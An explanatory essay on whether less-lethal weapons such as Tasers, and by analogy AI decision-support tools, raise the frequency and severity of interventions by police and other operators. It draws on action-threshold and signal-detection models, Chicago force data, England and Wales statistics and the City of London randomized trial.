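# How giving operators an AI capability changes how often and how hard they intervene

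## What it means to intervene more, and how a tool can cause it

A Taser is a hand-held weapon that fires two darts on thin wires and disables a person with an electric shock. A police officer who carries one can stop a man who resists arrest without wrestling him to the ground or drawing a gun. Before the department issued it, the same officer facing the same man might have kept talking, grabbed an arm, or reached for the pistol. The Taser changes the officer's options and the drawbacks of each, but it gives the officer no information about whether the man is dangerous.

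Criminologists and economists have studied whether changes like that make officers act more often or more harshly, mostly with Tasers and body-worn cameras. The same question now applies to software that sends patrols to a street when it detects gunshots, uses scores to mark posts for removal, or lists targets for an air force.

The operator is the person who decides whether to act, such as a police officer, content moderator, security guard or military commander. An intervention is an action the operator takes against a person, post or target, such as a stop, a removal or a strike. A decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends or predicts while a person makes the final decision. A flag is a mark that software puts on a case that may need action. A false positive is a case that software flagged, or an operator acted on, without good reason. Accuracy is how well a tool separates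 cases that warrant action from those that do not.

### Counting interventions

The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by the number of occasions on which one was possible. Those occasions might be encounters, posts or shifts, and the choice can change the rate considerably. The Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025) counts one officer's use of force on one person as one report, so two officers who hold down the same man produce two reports. Police forces filed 812,449 reports in the year to March 2025. Home Office statisticians used the 39 percent of reports that were good enough for an estimate, and estimated that the number of people involved was about 73 percent of the number of reports.

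Outside London, Black people experienced force at 3.4 times the rate of White people, but that rate is per resident, not per encounter with police. The Home Office has no data on the ethnicity of everyone officers come into contact with, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from more encounters and how much from more force in each encounter.

Severity is how much harm or restriction an intervention imposes. English and Welsh forces record seven grades of Taser use, from drawing the weapon to firing it. Officers reported using Tasers and similar devices 33,421 times in one year, and they discharged the weapon in 8 percent of the cases where they stated the grade. So most of the "Taser uses" in a headline total are cases where an officer threatened someone with a Taser without discharging it. The total can also rise while some types of force become less common. PSNI's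 *Use of Force by the Police in Northern Ireland* (2026), the police service's own count, shows a 20 percent rise in uses of force over a year in which the use of Taser-type devices and police dogs fell.

When an officer fires a Taser, it may replace a baton blow that would have happened anyway, which is substitution, or it may be an added intervention where the officer would otherwise have done nothing. Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, note that most Taser research used the single force incident as its unit of analysis and measured whether anyone was injured in it. Such research can find fewer injuries per incident without detecting a rise in the number of incidents. Suppose 100 incidents with 40 injuries become 150 incidents with 45. Injuries per incident fall from 0.4 to 0.3, but total injuries rise by five.

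The number of interventions is the number of cases an operator notices multiplied by the share the operator acts on. A camera system that doubles the cases noticed, from 1,000 to 2,000, doubles the interventions even if the operator judges each case as before. The rate per case noticed stays the same, so the increase appears only in a rate per shift or per resident. A tool changes the share acted on only if it changes how the operator decides.

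### The action threshold

The action threshold is how sure an operator must be that action is warranted before acting. It follows from three quantities. Let B be the benefit of acting when action is warranted, compared with doing nothing. Let C be the harm of acting when it is not. Let k be the cost to the operator of acting at all: time, paperwork, the risk of a punch. If the probability that action is warranted is p, the expected payoff from acting is

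pB − (1 − p)C − k

and this is positive when

p > (C + k) / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If k is larger than B, the threshold is above 1 and the operator never acts, however clear the case. With k at zero, the formula is the one Pauker and Kassirer introduced to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. If a treatment does nine times as much good to the sick as harm to the healthy, a doctor should give it to anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of having the disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria on fairly weak suspicion because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy.

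Suppose an operator has a harsh and troublesome tool, with B = 4, C = 6 and k = 2. The threshold is 8/10, or 0.8. Replacing the tool with a milder and easier one, with C = 2 and k = 1, lowers the threshold to 3/6, or 0.5. Suppose also that the operator has 1,000 encounters, with p spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| | Threshold | Interventions | Warranted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh tool (C = 6, k = 2) | 0.80 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
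| Only the operator's cost falls (C = 6, k = 1) | 0.70 | 300 | 255 | 45 |
| Only the harm falls (C = 2, k = 2) | 0.67 | 333 | 278 | 56 |
| Milder and easier tool (C = 2, k = 1) | 0.50 | 500 | 375 | 125 |

With the milder tool, interventions rise from 200 to 500 and wrong ones from 20 to 125, though the operator knows as much about each person as before. The share of interventions that are wrong rises from one in ten with the harsh tool to one in four with the milder one.

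These numbers are invented. Even with the extra interventions, the milder tool raises the total payoff over all 1,000 encounters from 200 to 750, because the operator acts in 195 more cases that warranted it and does less damage in each mistake. If B were 10, the threshold with the milder tool would be 0.25, and 750 interventions would be the right number.

An operator who underestimates C, the harm from a wrong intervention, will intervene too often. Suppose the new tool looks mild, but a wrong intervention still does 6 units of harm. An operator who believes the figure is 2 will act 500 times, for a total payoff of 250. One who knew the true figure would act 300 times, for a total of 450. Officers could make a similar mistake by giving too little weight to the suspect's injuries. Ba and Grogger suppose that an officer may take at least partial account of those injuries, which leaves open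 how much.

*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) suggests that people decide roughly like this. Its 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, read cases of suspected lung clots and of leukaemia that might return, in which the ratio of benefit to harm varied. Fewer chose to treat as the threshold rose. The plain formula predicted individual choices less well than a version that included intuition and anticipated regret, even though the researchers had told participants what the formula recommended. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the prediction better than its exact numbers. The cases were also hypothetical and stated the benefits and harms, information that no patrol officer gets.

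### Routes from a tool to more interventions

The simplest way a tool can increase intervention is by helping the operator notice more cases. A gunshot detector, for example, sends officers to streets that nobody had phoned about. If those cases are weaker than the ones people report, officers may act on a smaller share of cases but still act on more in total.

A tool can also make acting easier, which lowers k. Removing a post with one click takes a moderator less time than writing up a reason for removing it.

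A milder option works mainly through C, but it does more than lower one threshold. In Ba and Grogger's model, an officer chooses between talking, a low level of force such as grabbing someone, and a high level such as using a gun. The officer weighs the expected time, injury to either party and possible discipline for each option, and chooses according to how hard the suspect resists. A Taser falls between low and high force. It may be less severe than a gun and safer for the officer than a struggle, so it can replace either. It may also be quicker than talking, and an officer who uses it instead of talking adds force where there would have been none.

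A label can change the operator's own estimate of p. If the score beside a post contains real information, the estimate should change. But an operator may give the label more weight than it deserves, or count it as new evidence when it only repeats information already on the screen.

Accountability for mistakes can also change the threshold for intervening. An officer who ignored an alert has to explain why if the alert was right. In the harsh-tool example, giving inaction a cost of 2 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. A camera that records the officer may instead raise the threshold by raising the expected cost of using force.

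Finally, the tool can change how the other person behaves. Someone who sees a weapon may give up or fight, so the officer may use less or more force even if their threshold for using it stays the same.

### Better judgment or a lower bar

We would also expect interventions to rise if the tool simply works. Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a scowl, which may mean anger or only concentration. Angry people scowl harder on average than people who are concentrating, but the two groups overlap, so an observer has to choose how intense a scowl must be to treat the person as angry. That cut-off is the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups relative to their spread. An observer can shift the criterion as the payoffs change, which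 connects the theory to the threshold formula.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, puts the theory in terms that suit any operator. An operator scores a hit by acting in a case that warrants it, and a false alarm by acting in one that does not. With H as the share of warranted cases that the operator acts on and FA as the share of unwarranted ones,

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

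c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity is d′. The criterion is c, and a positive c means caution.

In the invented example, 500 of the 1,000 encounters warrant action. With the harsh tool, the operator acts on 36 percent of those and 4 percent of the rest, which gives a d′ of 1.39 and a c of 1.05. With the milder tool, the operator acts on 75 and 25 percent, which gives a d′ of 1.35 and a c of 0. Sensitivity barely changes, but the operator's caution disappears. The small drop in d′ arises because evenly spread probabilities do not form the bell curves that the formula assumes. A tool that improved judgment might instead let the operator catch 75 percent of warranted cases while keeping false alarms at 4 percent. Interventions would still rise, to 395, but only 20 would be wrong, compared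 with 125 of 500 with the milder tool, and d′ would be 2.4.

H and FA are hard to measure outside a laboratory because both require knowing which cases warranted action, including those the operator let go. If an officer lets a man walk away, nobody checks whether he had a gun. In an experiment, the researcher knows who was armed. Scullin, Hebl and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot*, randomly assigned 40 young adults to normal or shortened sleep for four nights, then had them decide quickly whether to shoot men on a screen who did or did not hold a gun. The short sleepers were not measurably worse, as judged by d′, at telling armed men from unarmed men, but their criterion was lower (−0.155 against −0.025), so they were readier to shoot. The sample was small and included no police, and the shift came mainly from decisions about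 White targets. The study tested sleep loss rather than a tool, but it clearly shows a threshold moving without a measurable change in discrimination.

The theory also applies when an operator decides whether to take a machine's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates a person's general readiness to accept advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad. Accepting more advice improves the results if the machine is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse if it is less accurate. Automation bias therefore means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, not just agreeing with it often. It can add interventions through errors of commission, where the operator follows a bad recommendation, but it reduces them through errors of omission, where the operator fails to act because no alert came.

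Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice from a machine that one would accept from an equally reliable person. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how often people follow wrong advice and reject correct advice. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or enemy, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, 236 West Point cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but much of it may be attachment to one's first answer, because across the whole experiment neither group changed its answers significantly less often for an AI than for a human analyst.

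### Designs that isolate the effect

Comparing interventions before and after a tool arrives is rarely enough to show that the tool caused the change. Recorded use of Tasers and similar devices in England and Wales doubled between the year to March 2018 and the year to March 2021. The Home Office attributes the rise to some mixture of more trained officers, more devices and better record-keeping, and the totals alone cannot show how much each contributed.

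A randomized trial handles this by assigning the tool by chance, for example by tossing a coin for each shift. Over enough shifts, the only systematic difference between the two groups will be the tool and its effects. The main weakness in police work is leakage. Officers who work both kinds of shift may carry habits from one to the other, which makes the groups look more alike than they should.

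When a tool was not assigned at random, a difference-in-differences study can compare the change in a group that gets it with the change in a group that does not. If interventions per 1,000 encounters rise from 50 to 70 in a district that gets the tool and from 50 to 60 in one that does not, the estimated effect is 10 per 1,000. This estimate assumes that the first district would also have risen by 10 without the tool, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the two districts moved together beforehand, but they can never observe what the first would have done without the tool. Ba and Grogger used this design to study Chicago's 2010 decision to issue Tasers to patrol officers. Their comparison group was sergeants and training officers, who already had Tasers. Such a study estimates the effect of making the weapon available across all encounters, including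 those in which officers never drew it.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. If software flags every case that scores above 0.70, cases at 0.69 and 0.71 have nearly identical evidence, but only the second is flagged. Flags on suspicious Wikipedia edits are one example. This comparison is close to an ideal test of a label. If interventions jump exactly at the cut-off, the flag caused the jump, provided that nothing else changes there and nobody can move a case across. However, the estimate holds only near the cut-off. A flag might sway a moderator who is unsure about an edit but make no difference to one looking at obvious vandalism.

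## When officers get a milder weapon: Tasers and the total use of force

An officer can use a Taser in two ways. The officer can fire darts from up to 30 feet away, and the current makes the person's muscles contract, which may cause a fall. The officer can also press the device against the person, a "drive stun" that hurts but does not disable (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025, *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities*).

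Sierra-Arévalo (2019), in *Technological Innovation and Police Officers' Understanding and Use of Force*, traces the idea behind the Taser to a presidential commission that recommended non-lethal weapons for police in 1967. Jack Cover, a NASA scientist, patented the Taser in 1974. The number of US police agencies issuing it grew from 500 in 2000 to over 17,000 in 2013. Several large departments bought more Tasers because they expected officers to shoot fewer people.

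Police rarely shoot anyone, though, and they argue and scuffle with people every day. Most Taser uses must therefore replace something other than gunfire.

### What a Taser replaces

Suppose officers in a city make 1,000 arrests in which the person resists at least a little. The city then issues Tasers, and officers use them in 100 of the next 1,000 such arrests.

| | Without Tasers | With Tasers |
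|---|---|---|
| Talking only | 700 | 660 |
| Hands, batons or pepper spray | 295 | 237 |
| Taser | 0 | 100 |
| Gunfire | 5 | 3 |
| All force | 300 | 340 |

In this invented city, 2 of the 100 Taser uses replace gunfire, 58 replace other force and 40 replace talking. Officers therefore use force 40 more times than they would have without Tasers. The other 60 uses change how severe the force is but not how often officers use it. The city might still be better off, since avoiding two shootings could easily outweigh 40 extra shocks. But the city cannot tell from a count of Taser uses alone what each use replaced.

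Officers concerned for their own safety have a reason to use the Taser in place of both weaker and stronger force. In the Chicago records that Ba and Grogger analyzed, officers were hurt in 16.5 percent of incidents where a Taser was the highest force used. The figure was 26 percent for what they call intermediate force, such as pepper spray, and 53.6 percent for major force, such as punches, kicks and batons. Suspects were hurt in 36.9 percent of Taser incidents, compared with 22.3 percent for intermediate force and 41 percent for major force. Some of these gaps reflect how hard people fought rather than what the weapon did. Still, an officer who goes by these figures and mainly wants to avoid injury will prefer the Taser to pepper spray, while a suspect would often prefer pepper spray.

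### Chicago after March 2010

The Chicago Police Department issued about 400 Tasers to patrol officers in March 2010, aiming for one in every patrol car. Ba and Grogger obtained the department's force reports for 2005 to 2015, which cover 36,112 incidents, and classified each by the highest type of force used.

The comparison group is sergeants and field training officers, who already had Tasers. Before 2010, patrol officers who wanted a Taser at a scene may have called a sergeant to bring one, so the new policy could also have changed what sergeants did. For the comparison group, Ba and Grogger therefore used only incidents in which no patrol officer took part. Below, "sergeants" includes the field training officers, and rates are incidents per 100 officers per month.

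| | January 2005 to February 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers, firearm | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Patrol officers, all incidents | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants, Taser | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Sergeants, all incidents | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

In the first phase, patrol officers' Taser incidents and their total incidents both rose by 0.53. On those figures alone, we might think every Taser use was an added one. But sergeants' incidents also rose, by 0.25, and nobody had just given them Tasers. The difference-in-differences estimates allow for that:

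| Type of force | Effect, first phase | Effect, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.108 |
| Minor | −0.064 | −0.102 |
| Intermediate | −0.143 | −0.516 |
| Taser | +0.518 | +0.511 |
| Major | −0.023 | −0.139 |
| Firearm | +0.021 | −0.016 |
| All incidents | +0.277 | −0.378 |

The first-phase increase of 0.277 is just over 10 percent of patrol officers' earlier rate. Taser incidents rose by 0.518, so about half of the Taser uses seem to have added to the total use of force, while the other half replaced something else, mostly force milder than a baton blow. The estimated increase is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.168 and a 95 percent confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 0.6. The falls in minor and intermediate force are just as uncertain.

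Reporting rules may account for part of the increase. Officers had to report every Taser incident, but they had to report a hold on a passive person only if the person was hurt or claimed to be. An officer who used a Taser instead of an unreported hold would have added an incident to the data without using force more often. I doubt this explains most of the rise, because the department allowed Tasers only against people who actively resisted, and officers usually had to report force against such people anyway.

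In late 2012 the department bought a new model of Taser and required every officer who carried one to requalify. Since 2010 the manufacturer had added training material on heart and breathing risks and on officers' personal liability for excessive force. Patrol officers' Taser incidents fell by half. Ba and Grogger estimate that Tasers now replaced both milder and harsher force, and that total force fell by about 14 percent from its earlier level.

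This is hard to read as substitution, because a Taser use can replace at most one other incident, and the estimates show other types of force falling by 0.88 in total against a rise of 0.51 in Taser incidents. Officers might have avoided some of those other incidents merely by showing the weapon. A simpler explanation is that the estimated fall arises because sergeants' total rose and patrol officers' did not. Patrol officers' total was 2.63 in the second phase, almost the same as the 2.59 before they had Tasers.

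The sergeants also changed how they used force. Between the two phases, their Taser incidents fell by 0.29 and their intermediate-force incidents rose by 0.29, which suggests they went back from Tasers to pepper spray. If so, they no longer show what patrol officers would have done without Tasers. Ba and Grogger point out that the retraining reached both groups, so their design cannot isolate its effect. The new Taser model arrived at the same time. The training plausibly made officers more careful, which fits the halving of Taser use, but the evidence that Tasers reduced total force in Chicago is weaker than the estimate suggests.

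The first-phase result also depends on the comparison with sergeants. Before 2010, the gap between the two groups in total force incidents per 100 officers stayed roughly constant. When Ba and Grogger measured proportional changes instead, 7 of their 13 tests across all outcomes rejected parallel trends, so they preferred to measure absolute differences.

### Fewer injuries per incident, more incidents

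Chicago officers were less likely to be hurt in force incidents when they had Tasers. Before the change, about 32 percent of patrol officers' force incidents left an officer hurt. The change lowered that share by an estimated 6.5 percentage points in the first phase and 4.5 in the second. The number of incidents with an injured officer per 100 officers also fell, although the drop was statistically significant only in the second phase. Civilian injuries did not measurably fall in either phase, per incident or in total.

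In the first phase, the share of patrol officers' incidents that injured a suspect fell from 26 to 25 percent. But incidents rose by a fifth, so the number that injured a suspect rose from 0.68 to 0.78 per 100 officers per month. Most of that increase could be chance or a wider trend. After the comparison with sergeants, the estimated increase is 0.072, with a standard error of 0.057.

Injuries per incident can fall even if a Taser protects nobody. A man whom officers could have talked into handcuffs is less likely to put up a serious fight than one they would have had to wrestle. If officers use a Taser on him instead of persuading him, they add a force incident that probably involves no broken bones. This lowers the average injury rate even though his own risk has gone up.

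Most of the evidence in favor of Tasers uses the rate per incident. Some of the best-known results come from MacDonald and colleagues' 2009 study of 24,380 U.S. incidents. In Nielsen and colleagues' summary of the study, suspects were 65 percent less likely to be injured in Taser incidents than in incidents with other force, and injury risk fell by 30 to 53 percent after agencies adopted the weapon. These effects are large, and I see no reason to think dilution by milder cases explains all of them. But Nielsen and colleagues gave the study the lower of their two quality grades, and it did not count puncture wounds from the darts.

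The injury rate for Tasers depends heavily on whether punctures count as injuries. In one set of incidents that Ba and Grogger cite, 81 percent of people hit with a Taser were injured if punctures counted and 32 percent if they did not. Across the better-quality studies in the review by Nielsen and colleagues, the average injury rate was 27 percent for Tasers, 31 percent for physical force, 41 percent for batons and 6 percent for pepper spray. By those averages, a Taser is clearly milder than a baton, only slightly milder than physical force, and much harsher than pepper spray.

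In *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters*, Petersen, Koper and colleagues (2024) examined the severity of civilian injuries in 2,348 incidents from 17 US agencies. After adjusting for the officer, the civilian and the situation, they predicted that a Taser would lead to hospitalization or death in 13 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for pepper spray, 16 percent for impact weapons such as batons and 37 percent for dogs. Yet officers used the Taser in 72 percent of the incidents and pepper spray in 9 percent. The sample contains only incidents in which officers used one of these weapons, so it cannot show how many of them officers might have resolved by talking.

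Comparisons between agencies also tend to favor Tasers. *Comparing Safety Outcomes in Police Use-of-Force Cases* (Taylor and colleagues, 2009) matched agencies that had Tasers with agencies that did not. Those with Tasers did better on six of nine safety measures, including severe injuries to suspects, but had no fewer suspect deaths.

The benefit to officers may depend on how many of them carry the weapon. Podratsky, in a University of Virginia economics thesis, estimated that injuries to officers from unarmed assaults fell by 38 percent when departments gave Tasers to a select group. When departments extended them to all patrol officers, injuries were 7 percent higher than without Tasers. Perhaps the select group had more training or took the Taser only to calls that needed one. This is a single student thesis, but it is a reason not to assume that results from a limited rollout will hold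 in a general one.

### Did Tasers replace gunfire?

Sierra-Arévalo observed and interviewed officers in three large urban departments between 2014 and 2018. Officers said they sometimes used a Taser when they believed the law would have let them shoot, especially when the person was mentally ill. They also described threatening people with the Taser to make them comply, which leaves no physical trace.

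The Chicago data show no sign that Tasers replaced firearms. The estimated effect on firearm incidents was slightly positive in the first phase and slightly negative in the second, and neither estimate was statistically significant. Ba and Grogger (2019), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms*, returned to the question with an event study, which tracks outcomes around the date of a change, and again found a large rise in Taser use but no fall in firearm use.

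Both accounts could be right. Officers could lawfully shoot much more often than they do. An officer who uses a Taser in one of those situations may sincerely believe that it saved a life, when without it the officer would most likely have kept talking or waited for help. The Chicago numbers are also small, with officers using firearms in 733 incidents over eleven years. The second-phase estimate of −0.016, against an earlier rate of 0.05, would be a fall of about a third, but with a standard error of 0.014, the data fit anything from a much larger fall to a modest rise. They do count against the hope that shootings would drop in step with the arrival of Tasers.

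A training exercise had a more hopeful result. Researchers put 64 officers through staged encounters and gave half of the officers a Taser in addition to their usual weapons. When faced with a potentially lethal threat, 17 officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 officers with Tasers. Ba and Grogger, who describe the experiment, doubt that the result of such a small study on a training ground carries over to the street, where officers have more to lose if the Taser fails.

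Tasers sometimes fail. WCBE's *Despite Widespread Use, Police Rate Tasers As Less Effective Than Believed* (2019) reports that in Zion, Illinois, in 2016, Charles Hollstein kept struggling after two Tasers failed to subdue him, and an officer shot him dead. Nobody can know whether officers without Tasers would have shot him sooner or not at all. A Taser that fails leaves an officer closer to an angrier person, with fewer options, so shootings that follow failures may offset some of the shootings that Tasers prevent.

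More recent evidence comes from the US Courts of Appeals, which have differed, and sometimes changed course from one year to the next, on when using a Taser counts as excessive force. Sophia Hatz, Courtenay Monroe and Kristine Eck used those changes in a difference-in-differences study, announced in UC Merced's *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (2024). The summary *Appeals Court Rulings on Tasers Linked to More Fatal Police Shootings* gives the finding in its title. One possible mechanism is that officers who fear legal trouble over a Taser reach for a gun instead, which would mean that Tasers had been replacing some gunfire. This need not contradict the Chicago findings, because officers who have relied on a Taser for years may respond to losing it quite differently from officers who have never had one.

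### Overuse and repeated shocks

The officers in Sierra-Arévalo's study also thought that young, inexperienced colleagues used the Taser when the situation did not call for it, partly because everyone regarded it as the safe choice. Police researchers use the term "lazy cop syndrome" for a related worry, that officers turn to the Taser early instead of talking or using their hands. Interviews cannot establish how often this happens, and the officers may be exaggerating, since veterans in any job complain about newcomers. But the interviews do offer a reason why a weapon's reputation for mildness could lower the action threshold, which injury statistics cannot provide.

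Counts of incidents miss a second kind of excess, because they treat one short shock the same as several long ones. Of the 2,557 reports in which English and Welsh officers discharged a Taser in the year to March 2025, 22 percent involved more than one firing, and 10 percent involved a shock longer than the standard five seconds, according to the Home Office. In Colorado Springs in 2018, an officer shocked a man eight times as he resisted handcuffs, and the man died. The city agreed in 2025 to pay $3.2 million to settle the lawsuit, the Miami Herald reported.

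Deaths are too rare for most studies to measure well. Nielsen and colleagues list one study in which sudden deaths in custody were 6.4 times as frequent after agencies adopted Tasers as before, but they also gave this study their lower quality grade. A before-and-after comparison of so few deaths is weak evidence that Tasers caused the rise.

### England and Wales

Most police officers in England and Wales carry no gun, so a Taser is usually an alternative to hands, batons and pepper spray. Officers filed 2,557 reports of Taser discharges in the year to March 2025, while police shot at people in four incidents, according to the Home Office's *Police use of firearms statistics, April 2024 to March 2025*. The highest annual number of such shootings since comparable records began in 2009 is 13. Even if Tasers had kept the number from reaching 13 again, they would have replaced gunfire in only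 nine incidents, and well over 2,000 discharges would still have replaced some other kind of force or no force at all.

In another 30,262 Taser reports that year, officers did not discharge the weapon. The national figures record only the highest grade of use in each report, so an incident in which an officer draws, aims and fires is counted only as firing. "Red-dotting", or putting the laser sight on the person, seems to be the most common grade. The Home Office reports that it fell by 135, or 0.8 percent, which implies roughly 17,000 cases, about half of all Taser reports.

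One police force gives a fuller breakdown. Northamptonshire Police's *Taser Framework* (2026) lists 807 incidents in the twelve months to April 2026:

| Type of use | Previous 12 months | Last 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn | 265 | 255 |
| Aimed | 94 | 101 |
| Red-dotted | 389 | 477 |
| Arced (sparked as a warning) | 24 | 20 |
| Fired | 51 | 52 |
| All incidents | 751 | 807 |

The types add up to more than the total, so some incidents evidently appear under more than one type. Taser incidents rose by 7.5 percent, almost entirely because officers pointed the laser at people more often. They fired the Taser only one more time than the year before.

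Nationally, recorded Taser use doubled between 2018 and 2021 and has stayed roughly level since. The Home Office's *Police use of force statistics* page warns that figures from April 2017 onward are not comparable with earlier ones, because the recording method changed, so the longer trend is harder to judge. Better recording after that date would also have raised the count, especially for drawing and aiming, which leave no cartridge to account for.

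Training more officers, by contrast, produces real additional uses. If 10,000 officers each use a Taser once a year and the police train 10,000 more who do the same, uses double but the rate per trained officer stays the same. Whether the public experiences more force overall depends on how much force the new carriers used before they had Tasers.

It is hard to isolate the effect of Tasers by comparing officers who carry them with officers who do not. *Policing with and without Tasers* (2026), a descriptive study of England and Wales, shows that authorization is concentrated among frontline officers. Authorized officers report more assaults on themselves and are less confident that Tasers reduce assaults, possibly because they do more dangerous work. The City of London trial avoided this problem by allocating Tasers to shifts at random.

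### From Tasers to software

AI tools can give an operator a similar middle option. A moderator who could only delete a post or leave it alone might get a button that limits how many people see it. Some of the posts the moderator restricts would otherwise have been deleted, which is more lenient on the people who posted them, but others would have been left alone. Chicago's first phase suggests that the second group can be large even when the people who introduced the tool were thinking only of the first. A rise in restrictions could come from either group, so a platform that wants to know which is larger has to compare the numbers of deletions, restrictions and posts left alone before and after it adds the button.

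The comparison is weak in several places. Tasers appeal to officers largely because they protect them from physical attack, a risk moderators don't face when they act on a case. Moderators mainly save time and effort, which may influence each decision less but affects thousands of decisions a day. An officer with a Taser still has to meet people one at a time, whereas software can find new cases and offer a mild response to each. Unlike a Taser, the software may also assess cases accurately, in which case some of the added interventions are ones the moderator should already have been making.

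## How a visible weapon changes an encounter: the City of London trial

A Taser may change an encounter even if the officer never draws it. The best evidence comes from the City of London Police, a small force in the capital's financial district, which was the first in England and Wales to test Tasers more widely among frontline officers. The criminologist Barak Ariel and his colleagues ran a randomized trial during the rollout. According to the University of Cambridge, they assigned Taser carriers to 400 shifts between June 2016 and June 2017 and compared these with 400 shifts that had none. Officers dealt with 5,981 incidents in all.

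Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019), in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, found more force on the Taser shifts, and not only from the officers who carried the weapon:

| | Taser shifts compared with shifts without Tasers |
|---|---|
| Force by officers carrying a Taser | 48% higher |
| Force by colleagues without one | 19% higher |
| Force by all officers | 23% higher |
| Assaults on officers | 6 against 3 |
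| Complaints | 5 against 9 |

Officers drew a Taser only nine times during the trial and fired it in two of those cases. Most of the extra force must therefore have been of other kinds, which ranged from handcuffing and restraint to CS spray. If those nine cases alone explained the 23 percent rise, officers on the other shifts would have used force only about 39 times in some 3,000 incidents, which is hard to believe if handcuffing counts as force. In Chicago, by contrast, officers used the Taser itself in the extra incidents.

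Published accounts of the trial differ somewhat. The lecture slides *What Police Wear and Why It Matters* (Ariel, 2019) give 678 shifts over six months rather than 800 over a year. They also put carriers at about 40 percent of the officers on a Taser shift. With that share and a common baseline, increases of 48 percent for carriers and 19 percent for the other officers would average about 31 percent, not 23. Carriers may have handled less than 40 percent of the incidents. The direction of the result is the same in every account, but the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

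### Provoked suspects, bolder officers or fuller records

Ariel and colleagues think that suspects who see the Taser take it as a threat and become more aggressive, and that officers respond with more force. This would explain the rise among colleagues without Tasers, since they face the same suspects.

The Taser might instead embolden the officer. An officer with a Taser to fall back on can risk grabbing an arm sooner, because a struggle that goes badly is less dangerous. This would lower the action threshold for every kind of force, including kinds that don't involve the Taser. The Taser could also embolden a colleague standing next to the carrier, though probably less, which fits the gap between 19 and 48 percent.

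A weapon may also slightly change what its holder perceives. Colorado State University's *Wielding a gun makes a shooter perceive others as wielding a gun* (2020) describes an experiment in which more than 200 students held either a fake gun or a spatula and judged whether people on a screen had a gun or a shoe. Those holding the gun took about 8 milliseconds longer to judge whether the other person was armed, which the researchers attributed to the effort of suppressing a response that the gun had primed. The effect is tiny, and the students held the gun rather than wearing it on their belts.

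Ariel argues that officers did not start the trouble, since neither injuries to suspects nor complaints rose. This is weak evidence. If 14 complaints were divided at random between two equal sets of shifts, the split would be at least as uneven as nine to five about four times in ten. An officer who handcuffs a man a minute too early is also unlikely to injure him, and the man may never complain.

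The third possibility is that encounters did not change much, and officers on Taser shifts attended different calls or recorded more of the force they used. In the national figures, the Home Office counts handcuffing as force even when the person cooperates. Officers could easily leave that sort of force unrecorded, and those who had recently done Taser training might be more careful to record it. The national change in recording in April 2017 fell within the trial year, but it would have affected both kinds of shift about equally. Recording could therefore explain the result only if officers on Taser shifts recorded force more diligently than officers on other shifts.

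### Did carriers simply get the dangerous calls?

Ché Donald, vice chair of the Police Federation of England and Wales, the staff association for rank-and-file officers, made this objection in *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*. He argued that dispatchers send officers with Tasers to calls where violence is more likely, so those officers use more force and suffer more assaults. This is plausible for ordinary policing, and it fits the higher rate of assaults that authorized officers reported in *Policing with and without Tasers*.

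Random assignment deals with part of the objection. Over hundreds of shifts, dangerous calls should arrive about as often on Taser shifts as on the others. Dispatchers can still choose who goes to each call within a shift, but this only moves dangerous calls from one officer to another. Suppose that every 1,000 incidents include 100 risky ones, that officers use force in 40 percent of risky incidents and 4 percent of the rest, and that Tasers have no effect at all. Dispatchers send carriers to 80 of the 100 risky incidents:

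| | Incidents | Risky | Uses of force | Force per 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift without Tasers | 1,000 | 100 | 76 | 76 |
| Taser shift, carriers | 400 | 80 | 45 | 112 |
| Taser shift, colleagues | 600 | 20 | 31 | 52 |

Carriers use force 47 percent more often than officers on the other shift, close to the 48 percent in the real trial. But their colleagues use it 32 percent less often, and the total does not change. In the City of London, the colleagues' rate rose by 19 percent and the total by 23 percent. Dispatching may well have inflated the 48 percent figure, but it cannot explain the other two increases unless the Taser shifts as a whole took on riskier work. That could have happened if, for example, frontline officers with Tasers kept calls they would otherwise have passed to a specialist unit.

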